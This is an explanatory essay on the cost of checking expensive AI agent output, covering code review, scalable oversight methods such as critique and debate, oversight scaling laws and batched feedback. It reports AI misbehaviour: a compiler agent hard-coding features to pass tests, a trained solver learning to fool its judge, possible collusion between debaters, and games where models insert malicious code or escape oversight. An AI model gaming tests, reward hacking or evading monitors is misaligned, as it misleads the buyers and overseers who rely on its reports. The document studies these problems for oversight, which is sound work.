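
At this speed, reading costs 30 cents a line, so it costs more than the run itself whenever the run produces more than about three lines per dollar. This can be true even when a run costs thousands of dollars, and cheaper computing will widen the gap. If the price of the compiler run fell by 90%, reading the result would cost 15 times as much as producing it.

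At 400 lines an hour, the $400 review in the running example covers about 1,300 lines, or 9% of the invoicing program. Reading everything would raise the cost of each attempt from $3,400 to $7,500 and the expected cost of a good answer to $18,750. The true figure would be lower because a reviewer can stop at the first fault that rules the program out, so it makes sense to look for such faults first.

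### Lattner's review of the C compiler

An expert can learn a lot from a small part of a program. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Chris Lattner (2026) describes examining the agents' code, design documents and change history. Lattner created the C compiler Clang and LLVM, a widely used set of tools for building compilers.

Much of Lattner's review is favourable. He calls the compiler real progress, praises its design documents and compares it to a competent textbook implementation that a strong team of undergraduates might build early in a project. But he criticises several design choices that seem meant to pass tests instead of solving the general problem. Ben's Bites' *Claude's C Compiler shows AI elevates the role of human judgment* summarises one of these criticisms as hard-coding things to pass tests. Lattner concludes that the compiler wouldn't work well far beyond its test suite, and thinks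 the public list of bugs seems to confirm this.

A 99% pass rate can't reveal that problem, because the same tests shaped the design. Carlini, who ran the project, warned that it is easy to see tests pass and assume the job is done. He judged the code reasonable but nowhere near what an expert would write.

Lattner also raised a legal question. Some observers had noticed that parts of the compiler closely resembled existing code, including standard files that come with other compilers. Lattner finds it ridiculous to criticise an AI for learning from earlier compilers, but thinks the boundary between learning and copying is unclear. Anyone who plans to sell a program has to care whether its code was copied, and ordinary tests don't check for that.

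This is one expert's opinion, and Lattner didn't measure how often the compiler fails on new programs. Few buyers could hire a reviewer with his experience, but they can copy his method by looking at the overall design and the known bugs and asking whether the program would handle something new. The invoicing buyer could ask a programmer to add a new tax rate. If that takes ten minutes, the design is probably sound. If it means editing 40 places, the program has a serious fault that running last year's orders could not reveal.

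### Whether the price biases the reviewer

People who have paid a lot for an answer may judge it too kindly. The best-known evidence concerns sunk costs, money already spent that can't be recovered. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, found that people who had paid more for a theatre season ticket went to more plays over the next six months. In their questionnaires, people who had already put money into a project also overestimated its prospects. The second result is closer to the problem of reviewing an expensive program.

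In *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste*, Zhu and Feldman (2025) repeated three related studies from a 1996 paper by Arkes on people's wish to avoid waste, and two replicated. However, the studies used imagined scenarios, and participants didn't have to judge the quality of a piece of work.

In three experiments reported in *Do we listen to advice just because we paid for it?* (Gino, 2008), people relied more on advice they had paid for than on free advice of the same quality. The British Psychological Society notes that they relied on it even more when the price was higher. If this were true of AI, people would find a $3,000 answer more convincing than the same answer for $3.

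However, the finding has little independent support. No direct replication seems to exist, and the paper's page on Many Co-Authors, a site about the origins of the data in Gino's papers, has no statement from the author and no replication plans. A larger experiment suggests the opposite. Ronayne and Sgroi (2018), in *Ignoring Good Advice*, let 1,503 people submit either their own score on a task or an adviser's higher one. About a quarter of the time they kept their own score and lost money, and they were less likely to use an adviser who was relatively well paid. The subjects didn't pay the adviser themselves, and the researchers think envy played a part. Few people envy a coding agent, so neither experiment is a good guide to how a buyer would behave.

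The evidence for automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output without enough checking, is more direct. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments as they gained experience, dropping from about 1.0 to 0.8 per review. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over roughly the same period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

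Yu and colleagues think that reviewers got used to approving the agents' work, but the study had no measure of that work's quality. If the agents improved, approving more of their code and commenting less would be reasonable. Only 52% of the reviewers became more approving, while 28% became less so. Most of the changes were also cheap and routine, and someone who buys one $3,000 run a month has little chance to form a habit of approving.

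None of these researchers varied the price of an AI system's answer, so nobody knows whether a high price makes reviewers more lenient, stricter or neither. But some precautions cost almost nothing. The buyer can give the program to an expert who didn't commission the run, avoid telling the expert what the run cost, and pay them the same fee whatever the verdict.

### Reviewing the only answer

For the invoicing program, the $400 could go as follows.

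1. **Write the acceptance criteria before the result arrives.** Sort possible faults into those that rule the program out, those that need a repair and those that don't matter. A wrong tax amount rules it out. An unclear error message needs a repair. A buyer who writes this list after reading the program may adjust it, perhaps without noticing, to fit what the agent delivered.
2. **Run the hidden tests.** There is no point in paying an expert to read a program that fails them badly.
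3. **Spend 20 minutes on the design.** Look at how the parts fit together, and search for order numbers or amounts written directly into the code. These may be a sign that the program recognises the test orders.
4. **Spend two hours on the riskiest 400 lines.** These are the places where a mistake would be expensive and the tests are weak, such as refunds in foreign currencies and anything that writes to the customer database. A cheap model judge can suggest places to look, but the expert should choose some without its help.
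5. **Spend an hour on ten functions chosen at random,** about 200 lines in all. A function is a short, named piece of a program. The random choice matters because the buyer's idea of what is risky may be wrong, and the agent may have made mistakes in parts that nobody worried about.

Taking a break between steps 4 and 5, and another in the middle of step 4, keeps each session within SmartBear's limits.

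The random sample is good at finding common problems and bad at finding rare ones. Suppose a share f of the functions have a serious fault and the expert notices half of the faults in the code they read. The chance of finding at least one in ten functions is

1 − (1 − f/2)¹⁰.

The chance that the expert's sample includes at least one faulty function is 80% if three functions in ten are faulty, 40% if one in ten is, and 10% if one in 50 is. If the expert finds nothing wrong, the buyer still can't be 95% confident that fewer than half of the functions are faulty, so the buyer should rely much more on the hidden tests.

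Paying for more reading is often worthwhile. When a fault that reaches customers costs an extra $20,000, another hour of the expert's time pays for itself if it raises the chance of catching such a fault by 0.6 percentage points. The $4,500 full reading is worthwhile if it raises that chance by more than about 23 points. For a program that only the buyer will use and can easily correct, even $400 of reading may be too much.

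The agent could also write notes to guide the reviewer. At Cisco, authors added such notes to about 15% of reviews, and reviewers found hardly any faults in those changes. SmartBear looked at 300 of these reviews and concluded that the authors had noticed and fixed their own mistakes while writing the notes. The other possible explanation was that the notes had stopped reviewers from thinking for themselves, but reviewers often argued with the notes and examined other parts of the code.

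With an agent, the second explanation is a bigger worry because a model can fluently justify a mistake it hasn't detected. The buyer can get most of the benefit by asking for the notes before the run ends, while the agent can still fix any problems it finds. The expert should then read the random sample before the notes.

### Repairing the answer or running again

When the review turns up a fault, the buyer can accept the program as it is, repair it or pay for a new run. Let R be the price of a repair, h the $400 review that follows it, s the chance that the repaired program is good, and V the $8,500 average cost of a good answer from a fresh start. If the repair fails, the buyer starts again, so the repair route costs R + h + (1 − s)V. That is less than V when

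s > (R + h)/V.

| Price of the repair | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|
| $300 | 8% |
| $1,500 | 22% |
| $3,000 | 40% |

A small repair is therefore nearly always worth trying. If a failed run means another run from the same brief will probably fail too, V is higher and the case for repair is even stronger.

Some evidence suggests that repairing agents' code works. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) describes 32 agent pull requests in which reviewers asked for specific changes that the agent could act on, and maintainers merged 30 of them. But reviewers seem to put this effort into changes that already look promising, so repairs probably succeed less often on an average program.

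Repairs can also cause new faults, as they often did near the end of the compiler project. If each repair creates a new fault with probability b, fixing n faults one at a time takes n/(1 − b) repairs on average. Fixing the eight hidden faults in the earlier example costs $5,600 if no repair creates a new fault, but $11,200 if half of them do, which is more than a new run costs. The buyer should stop repairing if more than about 34% of repairs create a new fault, because a new run is then cheaper.

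The type of fault matters more than the number of faults. A missing discount or a badly worded message affects one place, and a repair will probably work. But if the program stores each amount without its currency, nearly every part of it is wrong, and a hundred small repairs would leave the bad design in place. The buyer should then add to the brief that every amount must be stored with its currency, run the job again, and keep any parts that never handle money.

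## Using critique and debate when no one can check the answer alone

An expert who reads part of the invoicing program can recognise a wrong tax amount. Some expensive answers are harder to judge, because people often buy answers that nobody available could have produced. Suppose the buyer next spends $3,000 to have an agent check whether the company charged the right sales tax on last year's 40,000 orders, which went to 30 countries. The agent answers yes and gives its reasoning for every order. Nobody at the company knows the tax rules of all 30 countries, and a tax adviser would need more than 3,300 hours to spend five minutes on each order.

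Scalable oversight means methods meant to let people supervise AI work they couldn't reliably judge alone. Most use a second model, or a second copy of the same model, to direct the person to something small enough to check. The methods differ in how much extra work they need from the expensive model.

| Method | Extra work for the expensive model | Work for the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Critique | Look for a fault in the answer, once | Check the fault |
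| Debate | Argue both sides over several turns | Decide which side is right |
| Cross-examination | Write out every step, then look for a wrong one | Check one step |
| Prover-estimator debate | Split the claim into parts and estimate how likely each part is to be true | Settle a small part at the end |
| Prover-verifier games | None per answer, but extra training | Follow a clearer answer |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | None per answer, but extra training | Label training examples |

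### Asking for one critique

In 2024 OpenAI introduced CriticGPT, a model trained to point out bugs in code. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises research on models like this. The critics helped people find flaws in code and summaries but also flagged problems that didn't exist. Larger models were better critics, but their own answers were harder to criticise, so it isn't obvious whether judging gets easier or harder as models improve.

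Elasky and colleagues then tested critics with five pairs of models. In each pair, the stronger model proposed an answer to a programming problem or a visual puzzle from ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor to the puzzles that o3 attempted. A second copy of the stronger model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. The weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. For comparison, the researchers ran a "consultancy" version, in which the judge heard only from the model that proposed the answer.

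Some of these judges could rarely solve the puzzles on their own. Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5% of them, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it was judging, solved 62.5%.

The critic raised the judge's F1 score, which counts right and wrong answers equally, by 7 to 16 points with three of the five pairs and made no difference with the other two. Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong answers. False accepts fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while false rejects hardly changed. If the fallible judge in the running example passed 12% of bad answers instead of 20%, 83% of the answers it passed would be good instead of 75%.

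The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said instead of just summarising it. One judge that got no benefit, gpt-oss-20B, did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a buyer can test both conditions cheaply on old answers of known quality. A human judge could also write down which facts they looked up before reaching a verdict.

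Longer arguments made little difference. Judges who read only the critic's opening statement reached the same verdict in 94–99% of cases as judges who also read the rebuttals. On programming problems, two independent advisers in favour of an answer helped judges less than one critic did.

When the critics were wrong, they had usually approved a bad answer instead of inventing a fault. If the critic says an order from Norway has the wrong tax rate, the adviser can confirm it in five minutes, but finding nothing wrong with 40,000 orders is much weaker evidence that they are all correct.

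### Debate before human judges

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a method of oversight in 2018. Two equally capable models argue for opposite answers, and a person decides which is right. The method depends on convincing lies being harder to tell than to refute.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test with people, with 507 participants in five experiments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate of three short turns per side, and chose again. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the participants began with a mistaken belief.

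Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. In the consultancy version, one model argued for an answer that might be true or false, and the participant could question the model. Accuracy in that version fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The rise is statistically significant, but the judges started below the 50% expected from random guessing, so some of the improvement may be a recovery from an unlucky start. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, which would give the final figure a margin of error of about ten points, so it is not clearly better than chance. A buyer shouldn't accept a $3,000 answer just because one non-expert found its defender more convincing.

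Combining several people's verdicts, with more weight given to confident ones, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate before giving a final answer didn't help; accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Paying three judges to decide separately is therefore better than paying for them to meet.

Judges were also right more often when they were confident. Among judges who had read a debate about the statement, 61.3% of all verdicts were right, compared with 75.0% of those given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only 28% of verdicts were that confident. The buyer can treat the rest as undecided and pay for more checking.

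Debaters also seem to help most when they know something the judge doesn't. Elasky and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which debaters argued about a text the judge couldn't see. Debate beat consultancy because the debaters quoted the relevant passages, and the advantage shrank when the judge could read the text too. The tax question is similar, because the agent has read 30 countries' rules and the adviser hasn't. But the adviser has to be able to look up any rule a debater quotes, because otherwise a debater could make one up.

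### Persuasive arguments for wrong answers

Replacing the human judge with a cheaper model would save most of the $150 an hour that a specialist might charge, but Carro and colleagues found that debate was much less reliable with model judges. Reading the debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. Gemma-3-4B, a very small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. These judges already knew many of the answers, so a debate had more chances to mislead them than to inform them.

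The researchers also formed panels of model judges, gave some a true belief about the topic and others a false one, and had them discuss each debate. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who alone held the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a judge who alone held the wrong answer switched to the right one only 17.7% of the time. The pattern reversed in panels of different models, where lone correct judges gave up their answer 18.7% of the time and lone incorrect judges switched to the right one 25.8% of the time. Going from three judges to seven did not significantly improve results, so here too the mix of judges mattered more than their number.

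Training can make the problem worse, because a model rewarded for winning debates may learn to win them with bad arguments. To study this, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with a weaker model, Flash Lite, as the judge. In ordinary training, the judge saw only the solution, and the model was rewarded if the judge accepted it. In debate training, a second copy of the model criticised the solution before the judge decided, and received whatever share of the reward the solver didn't.

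In the ordinary version, the solver learned to fool the judge, so its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With debate, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% in the ordinary version, and 77.3% when an exact answer checker replaced the judge. Debate's two-point gain is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

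But debate worked only with a strict word limit on the critic. In early experiments without one, the critiques kept getting longer, and the critic won nearly every time because the judge favored longer ones. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that such a short critique may leave out useful detail. For the tax question, 150 words are enough to name an order and the rule it breaks, but perhaps not to explain a disagreement about a tax treaty.

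A buyer can copy the word limit at no cost. The buyer can also require each critique to name one fact the judge can look up, so the judge doesn't have to rely only on how persuasive the writing is.

### Checking a single disputed step

In theory, a judge can settle a debate about a huge piece of work by looking at a tiny part of it. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) worked out how small that part can be. Suppose a yes-or-no answer comes from a computation with *s* simple steps, each of which combines two earlier values. The debate goes as follows.

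1. One debater, Alice, writes down the result of every step.
2. The other, Bob, either accepts them all or names one step whose result doesn't follow from its two inputs.
3. The judge checks that step.

If Alice's final answer is false, at least one of her steps must be wrong, so Bob can always find one to name. If all her steps are right, any step that Bob names will pass the check. The judge needs log₂ *s* bits to read which step Bob named, one bit for Alice's result and two for its inputs. The total is at most

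log₂ *s* + 3.

For a billion steps, that is 33 bits. Doubling the size of the computation adds only one more.

The main theorem extends this to every problem that debate can settle efficiently. These problems form the class PSPACE/poly, roughly those a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. For a question *n* bits long, the judge never needs to read more than a fixed multiple of log *n* bits. No method can do much better, because the judge must read at least log₂ *n* bits when the answer depends on every bit of the question.

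The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge never misjudges the disputed step. It also measures only how much the judge has to read. Alice still has to write down a billion results and Bob has to search them, so the method saves the judge's time by giving the models more work. That is a good trade if the judge charges $150 an hour and the models are cheap to run, but it may not be when a run costs $3,000.

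An earlier method, doubly-efficient debate, limits the debaters' work as well. According to Elasky and colleagues, an honest debater needs only polynomial time, meaning its work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, and a dishonest opponent gains nothing from exponentially more computing power. The theory treats human judgement as an oracle, which *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) defines as a function that answers yes or no to any particular question. The aim is to consult this oracle as rarely as possible.

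People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes a version in which the oracle's answers can be random. Alice claims that a computation that consults the oracle would answer "yes" at least two thirds of the time. She goes through the computation one bit at a time, stating the probability of each next bit. If Bob disputes one of these probabilities, the judge uses the oracle to settle only that dispute. The number of questions to the oracle grows more slowly than the computation, so people can supervise work they could not do themselves.

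These guarantees hold only when a job divides into steps people can judge. The tax question divides quite well, since an adviser can say which rate applies to children's shoes in Ireland. A question like "Should we open a warehouse in Poland?" is much harder to divide.

### Mistakes that neither side can find

A debater may know that an answer is wrong without being able to say where. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. She splits the possible divisors into 1,000 ranges and claims that none of them contains a divisor. Bob can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime. But to find the range that contains the smaller factor, he would have to factor the number, which may be beyond any computer. If he picks a range at random, he will almost certainly pick one where Alice is right, and the judge will side with her.

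Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Alice doesn't need to know where the mistake is either, so a model could produce one without intending to deceive anyone.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposed a way around the problem. Alice, the prover, still splits the claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, now gives a probability that each part is true instead of having to find the false one, and Alice has to show that one of his probabilities is wrong. In the example, Bob could give each range a 99.9% chance of containing no divisor. That is consistent with his belief that one of the 1,000 ranges contains a divisor, and Alice can't easily show that any single estimate is wrong if she can't find the factor herself. In the paper's overview, when there are *q* parts, an obfuscated argument can make Bob's probability wrong by at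 most 1/*q*².

The guarantee assumes stability, meaning roughly that small errors in the probabilities don't change the final answer. The claim that all 40,000 orders have the right tax isn't stable, because one mistake makes it false. The claim that the company owes less than $10,000 is more stable and is probably closer to what the buyer wants to know. Asking about the amount owed adds no cost and keeps a single trivial order from deciding the debate.

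For ordinary purchases, a buyer can take the simpler precaution of requiring the agent, in the brief, to present its work in parts that someone can check separately, and rejecting any argument that nobody can follow. The buyer will sometimes reject a correct answer, but this keeps the agent from getting a wrong one accepted because its argument is too hard to follow.

### Training models to give answers that are easier to check

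The remaining two methods change the model before anyone buys a run from it. In a prover-verifier game, which Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tested in 2024, developers train one model to write solutions that a much smaller model can check. They also train it to write convincing wrong solutions, so the small model learns to tell the difference. Elasky and colleagues note that the method aims to make the reasoning easy to follow, which isn't the same as making the conclusion true. A clearly written tax report would still save the adviser time and make the report's mistakes easier to spot.

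In weak-to-strong generalisation, a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor without copying all of its mistakes. Burns and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained strong models on labels from weak ones, and the strong models often outperformed their supervisors. The hope is that people could train models more capable than themselves in the same way. This method can't be used to check a $3,000 answer that someone has already bought, because it improves the model's answers in general but doesn't show whether a particular answer is correct.

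Critique and debate both need thousands of training examples, so a developer has to pay for them and spreads the cost over every customer. A buyer can benefit only by choosing a model whose developer has used these methods.

### What the extra turns would cost

Suppose a debate has six turns, and each costs $20 because the models only have to explain or question existing work. If a specialist judge spends two hours on it at $150 an hour, the debate adds $420, or 14%, to the cost of the $3,000 run. But if every turn requires a new search as long as the original run, the six turns cost $18,000 and the judge brings the total to $18,300, enough to buy six more complete runs instead.

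The published experiments resemble the case where each turn is cheap. A whole debate in Carro and colleagues' study was at most 600 words long. The stronger models in Elasky and colleagues' study solved 60–74% of the problems but correctly judged 76–91% of answers, so a critic can sometimes recognise a wrong answer without being able to find the right one. But a model can work through any of these questions in a single reply, so the experiments can't show what a turn would cost on a job that takes a day. This is probably the biggest gap in the evidence.

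Defending the answer to the tax question would be cheap, because the agent can look up its notes on any challenged order and explain which rule it applied. The critic's cost depends on how common the mistakes are. The original run cost 7.5 cents an order. If 1% of the orders are wrong, checking 300 random orders at that price costs about $23 and gives the critic a 95% chance of finding a mistake. If only one order is wrong, the critic has to check half of them on average, which costs $1,500, and all 40,000 to be sure. In that worst case, the total is $3,400 for one $3,000 search, five $20 turns and the judge.

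These costs are worth paying only if accepting a wrong answer would do enough damage. In the three pairs where critics helped, the rate of false accepts fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points. If 60% of answers are wrong, as in the running example, the chance that an answer is both wrong and accepted falls by 4.4 to 6 points. Dividing the cost of each option by that reduction gives the smallest loss per accepted wrong answer that would justify that option.

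| What the buyer pays for | Added cost | Worth it if a wrong answer would cost more than |
|---|---|---|
| One $20 critique and an hour of judging | $170 | $2,800 to $3,900 |
| Six cheap turns and two hours of judging | $420 | $7,000 to $9,600 |
| The same, but with one full search by the critic | $3,400 | $57,000 to $78,000 |
| Six full searches | $18,300 | $305,000 to $418,000 |

The table assumes that critics would help a human judge with a large job as much as they helped model judges with small ones, which nobody has shown. It also counts no benefit from the extra turns in longer debates, in line with Elasky and colleagues' finding that rebuttals made no difference. But even if the cheap critique helped only a fifth as much, it would still be worth its price when a mistake costs $20,000.

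A full search by the critic is harder to justify. The buyer should first try a critic with a small budget, perhaps $100, and ask it to check a random sample as well as anything that looks suspicious. If it finds several mistakes, the buyer already knows the answer is wrong and doesn't need to pay for the full search.

### Judges much weaker than the models they judge

A method that works when the judge is slightly weaker than the model may fail when the gap is large. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this with Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. If a model trying to get past oversight has rating *H* and the overseer has rating *G*, the overseer's chance of winning is

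1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

With equal ratings, each side wins half the time. An overseer rated 400 points lower wins only 9% of the time.

The researchers had models of different strengths play four games against each other. In one, a judge chose the right side of a debate. In another, an overseer looked for a hidden malicious change in a program. The other two were Mafia, a party game in which players try to identify a secret killer, and a simulation of an AI system trying to escape from a company. For each game, the researchers measured how a model's skill depended on its general ability, as rated by Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers.

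Better judges were more accurate in most of the debate tests, while better debaters weren't noticeably better at misleading them. This supports using debate and paying for a good judge. In the malicious code game, success at attacking rose faster with a model's general ability than success at catching attacks did. But the stronger attackers' changes were no harder to detect, only more likely to work.

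Engels and colleagues then estimated how well a weak model could oversee one rated 400 points higher. They allowed for oversight in stages, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. Every stage has to succeed, so if two stages each succeed 90% of the time, the whole process succeeds only 81% of the time. With the best number of stages, the estimated success rate was 51.7% in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% with malicious code and 9.4% in the escape simulation.

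A judge who picks a side at random in a debate is right 50% of the time, whereas guessing almost never wins the other games. So although debate's 51.7% looks far ahead of the other results, it is almost no help to someone deciding whether to rely on an answer.

The estimate is a projection from simple games and models that are now old, so the exact figure doesn't matter much. Elasky and colleagues' newer results are more encouraging, since Gemini 3 Flash benefited from a critic on puzzles it could rarely solve. In that experiment, though, the judge could check the critic's objection against the puzzle, and what the judge can verify may matter more than the general gap in ability.

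Engels and colleagues also warn that two capable debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge. Even without cooperating, two copies of the same model could miss the same mistake because they share a blind spot. Using another company's model as the critic reduces both risks at little or no extra cost.

### Judging research proposals

In some fields there is no answer key, and the best available standard is what experienced people think. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can match that standard in AI safety research. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience each scored research proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all 135 proposals. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals where one researcher was confident that one proposal was clearly better, and a model has to pick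 that proposal.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Nearly all the other models were close to the 50% expected from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on general tests of agents.

Both original figures are uncertain. With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points. The human figure combines scores from researchers who had often rated only one of the two proposals. For the 50 pairs where another researcher had rated both, agreement was 83%.

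Some of the models' mistakes look fixable. Baig and colleagues gave the models the same instructions the researchers had, which were not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, but the models still gave this too much weight. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same setting, it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs. Hiding the question improved models' scores on those pairs by 17 points. Swapping the order of the two proposals also changed models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points, so it is worth asking a model twice, with the order reversed, when comparing two plans.

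Fable 5 was the only model that improved with more computing in both versions of the test. It scored 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest. A commenter on *TASTE* objected that neither side had enough time to form a considered opinion. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and the models wrote little and couldn't search the web. The objection is fair, because the results only show how well people and models make quick judgements. Careful reviewers of a $3,000 plan might do better.

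The discussions seem to have helped. Before them, researchers agreed with an outside pair of colleagues 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Afterwards, agreement was 68% among confident judgements. The discussions cleared up simple misreadings as well as real disagreements. By contrast, Carro and colleagues found that discussion added nothing, but their participants were non-experts who had already read both sides of a debate. Experts may have more to tell each other. Higher agreement doesn't show that the judgements were right, since nobody knows which of these proposals would have produced the better research.

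Suppose a buyer has two plans and money to run only one. The better plan has a 60% chance of success and the worse one has 20%. Choosing at random gives a 40% chance, and a good answer costs $8,500 on average. If the model chooses, it picks the better plan 60% of the time, which raises the chance to 44% and lowers the average cost to about $7,700. If the expert chooses, they are right 77% of the time, so the chance is 51% and the cost is about $6,700. At ten minutes per plan and $150 an hour, the expert would charge $50 to judge both plans and would save about $1,000 more per good answer than the model does.

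## Giving feedback in a few large rounds

Suppose an expert's reading and the hidden tests have produced eight requests for small repairs to the invoicing program. The buyer can send them to the agent one at a time and review the program after each repair, or send all eight together.

Every repair run has a fixed cost, because the agent has to read the program again before changing it and run the tests afterwards. Suppose this costs $200, each repair adds $100, and each review costs $400. Eight separate repairs then cost $5,600 with their reviews, while one run that makes all eight costs $1,400. If the reviewer needs a day per round, combining them also saves a week. If every comment needed a full run, eight rounds would cost $27,200, compared with $3,400 for one.

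The drawback of batching is that the buyer writes the eighth comment without seeing what the first seven did. Fixing one fault might remove another, create a new one, or show that a later comment was mistaken. A buyer who sends one comment at a time can revise the remaining ones after seeing each result.

This loss is usually smaller than the saving. Suppose 20% of the repairs in every batch go wrong, and the buyer has to resend those comments in the next round. Finishing all eight repairs then takes 2.2 rounds on average and costs about $2,300. If half went wrong, the cost would be about $4,250, which is still less than the $5,600 for separate repairs that all succeed the first time.

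The agent can also make some of the adjustments itself. If it makes the repairs in order, running the tests and saving its state after each one, it can tell which change broke something and undo it. Automatic tests are cheap enough to run after every repair, so only the human reviews need to come in batches.

### The theory of limited feedback

Mathematicians have studied a similar trade-off in bandit problems, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). A decision maker repeatedly chooses between options with unknown average payoffs and learns a little from each trial. Regret is how much less those choices earned than the best option would have earned on average. In the batched version, the decision maker sees results only after a whole group of trials has finished.

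Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015), in *Batched Bandit Problems*, had clinical trials in mind, where doctors treat many patients before they know how the first ones did. They considered two treatments, T patients and M batches. They proved that the best achievable loss in the worst case grows roughly as

T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M))).

The last column of the table shows the result for 10,000 trials. The values leave out constant and logarithmic factors, so they are useful only for comparing rows.

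| Batches | Chances to use feedback | Exponent | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 464 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.57 | 193 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.53 | 136 |
| 10,000 | after every trial | 0.5 | 100 |

Nearly all the benefit comes from the second and third batches. Results from the final batch arrive too late to use, so three batches correspond to a first answer and two corrections.

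The exponent for two batches comes from balancing two risks. Suppose the first batch has t trials, divided equally between the options. If one option is much worse, the loss in that batch is roughly t. If the options are nearly equal, t trials are too few to detect a difference smaller than about 1/√t, so the decision maker may choose the wrong option for the rest of the trials and lose about T/√t. Setting the two losses equal gives t = T^(2/3), or 464 trials out of 10,000.

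With three batches, the same balance puts the first look at the results after about 190 trials and the second after about 2,700. If the three batches were equal, the first look would come after 3,333 trials, by which time a bad option could have done a lot of damage. Perchet and colleagues show that equal batches do poorly when there are few of them. For a buyer, this is another reason to get the first feedback after a small part of the work, such as one module.

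*Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2019) proves that the same exponents hold for more than two options, although the loss also grows with the number of options. It also allows the decision maker to choose each batch's size after seeing the earlier results, but this flexibility helps very little in the worst case.

Simulations fit the theory fairly well. In Gao and colleagues' test, with three options and 50,000 trials, four batches performed nearly as well as a standard method that used feedback after every trial. Perchet and colleagues compared their five-batch plan with an algorithm that used about 50 batches. The algorithm generally had lower losses, but the plan did better in some cases, including one with normally distributed outcomes and 10,000 to 40,000 trials. In their example, a medical study that measures results six months after treatment would take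 a year and a half with their batches and as long as 28 years with the algorithm's.

These results apply only loosely to a few $3,000 runs. With five trials instead of 10,000, the formula gives 2.9 for two batches and 2.5 for three, a difference much smaller than the constant factors it leaves out. A bandit problem also has a fixed list of options, while an agent can respond to a comment with new work that may have new faults, so the buyer may need more rounds than the theory suggests.

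But the buyer's comments contain far more information than a bandit's payoffs. A payoff shows only how well one trial went, while a comment such as "this invoice is a cent too high because the program rounds too early" identifies the error and its cause. One such comment can be enough to fix the error.

### Feedback in batches for a language model

A recent chemistry experiment is closer to correcting an agent, because the model had to make new proposals after each piece of feedback. In *General-purpose LLMs as Constrained Crystal Composition Generators*, Oschinski, Ach and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 to suggest recipes for elpasolites, a family of crystals made of four elements in fixed proportions. Out of nearly 2 million possible recipes using 39 elements, the model had to find the 3,740 with the lowest formation energy, a measure of stability.

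When the model was given the energy of each recipe before proposing the next, it found an average of 3,577 of the 3,740 target recipes (96%) in 5,000 attempts. When it had to write all 5,000 proposals without feedback, it did far worse, mostly taking the example in its instructions and swapping in similar elements. With feedback, it quickly learned to put fluorine in one particular position, where 99.7% of the target recipes have it.

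The researchers then tried giving the feedback in batches of 10, 50, 100 and 250 proposals. Performance declined gradually as the batches grew, and batches of 10 to 50 kept much of the benefit of constant feedback.

Batching also made the model's work cheaper, because the model had to reread the full list of earlier proposals with each request. For 5,000 proposals, it would read about 12.5 million list entries if it made them one at a time, but about 250,000 in batches of 50.

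Even with the largest batches, the model got 20 rounds of results, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would do with two or three. The feedback was also just a number from a table. A chemist who could write "use fluorine here" after the first batch might have saved the model many rounds.

### Programmers who had to wait

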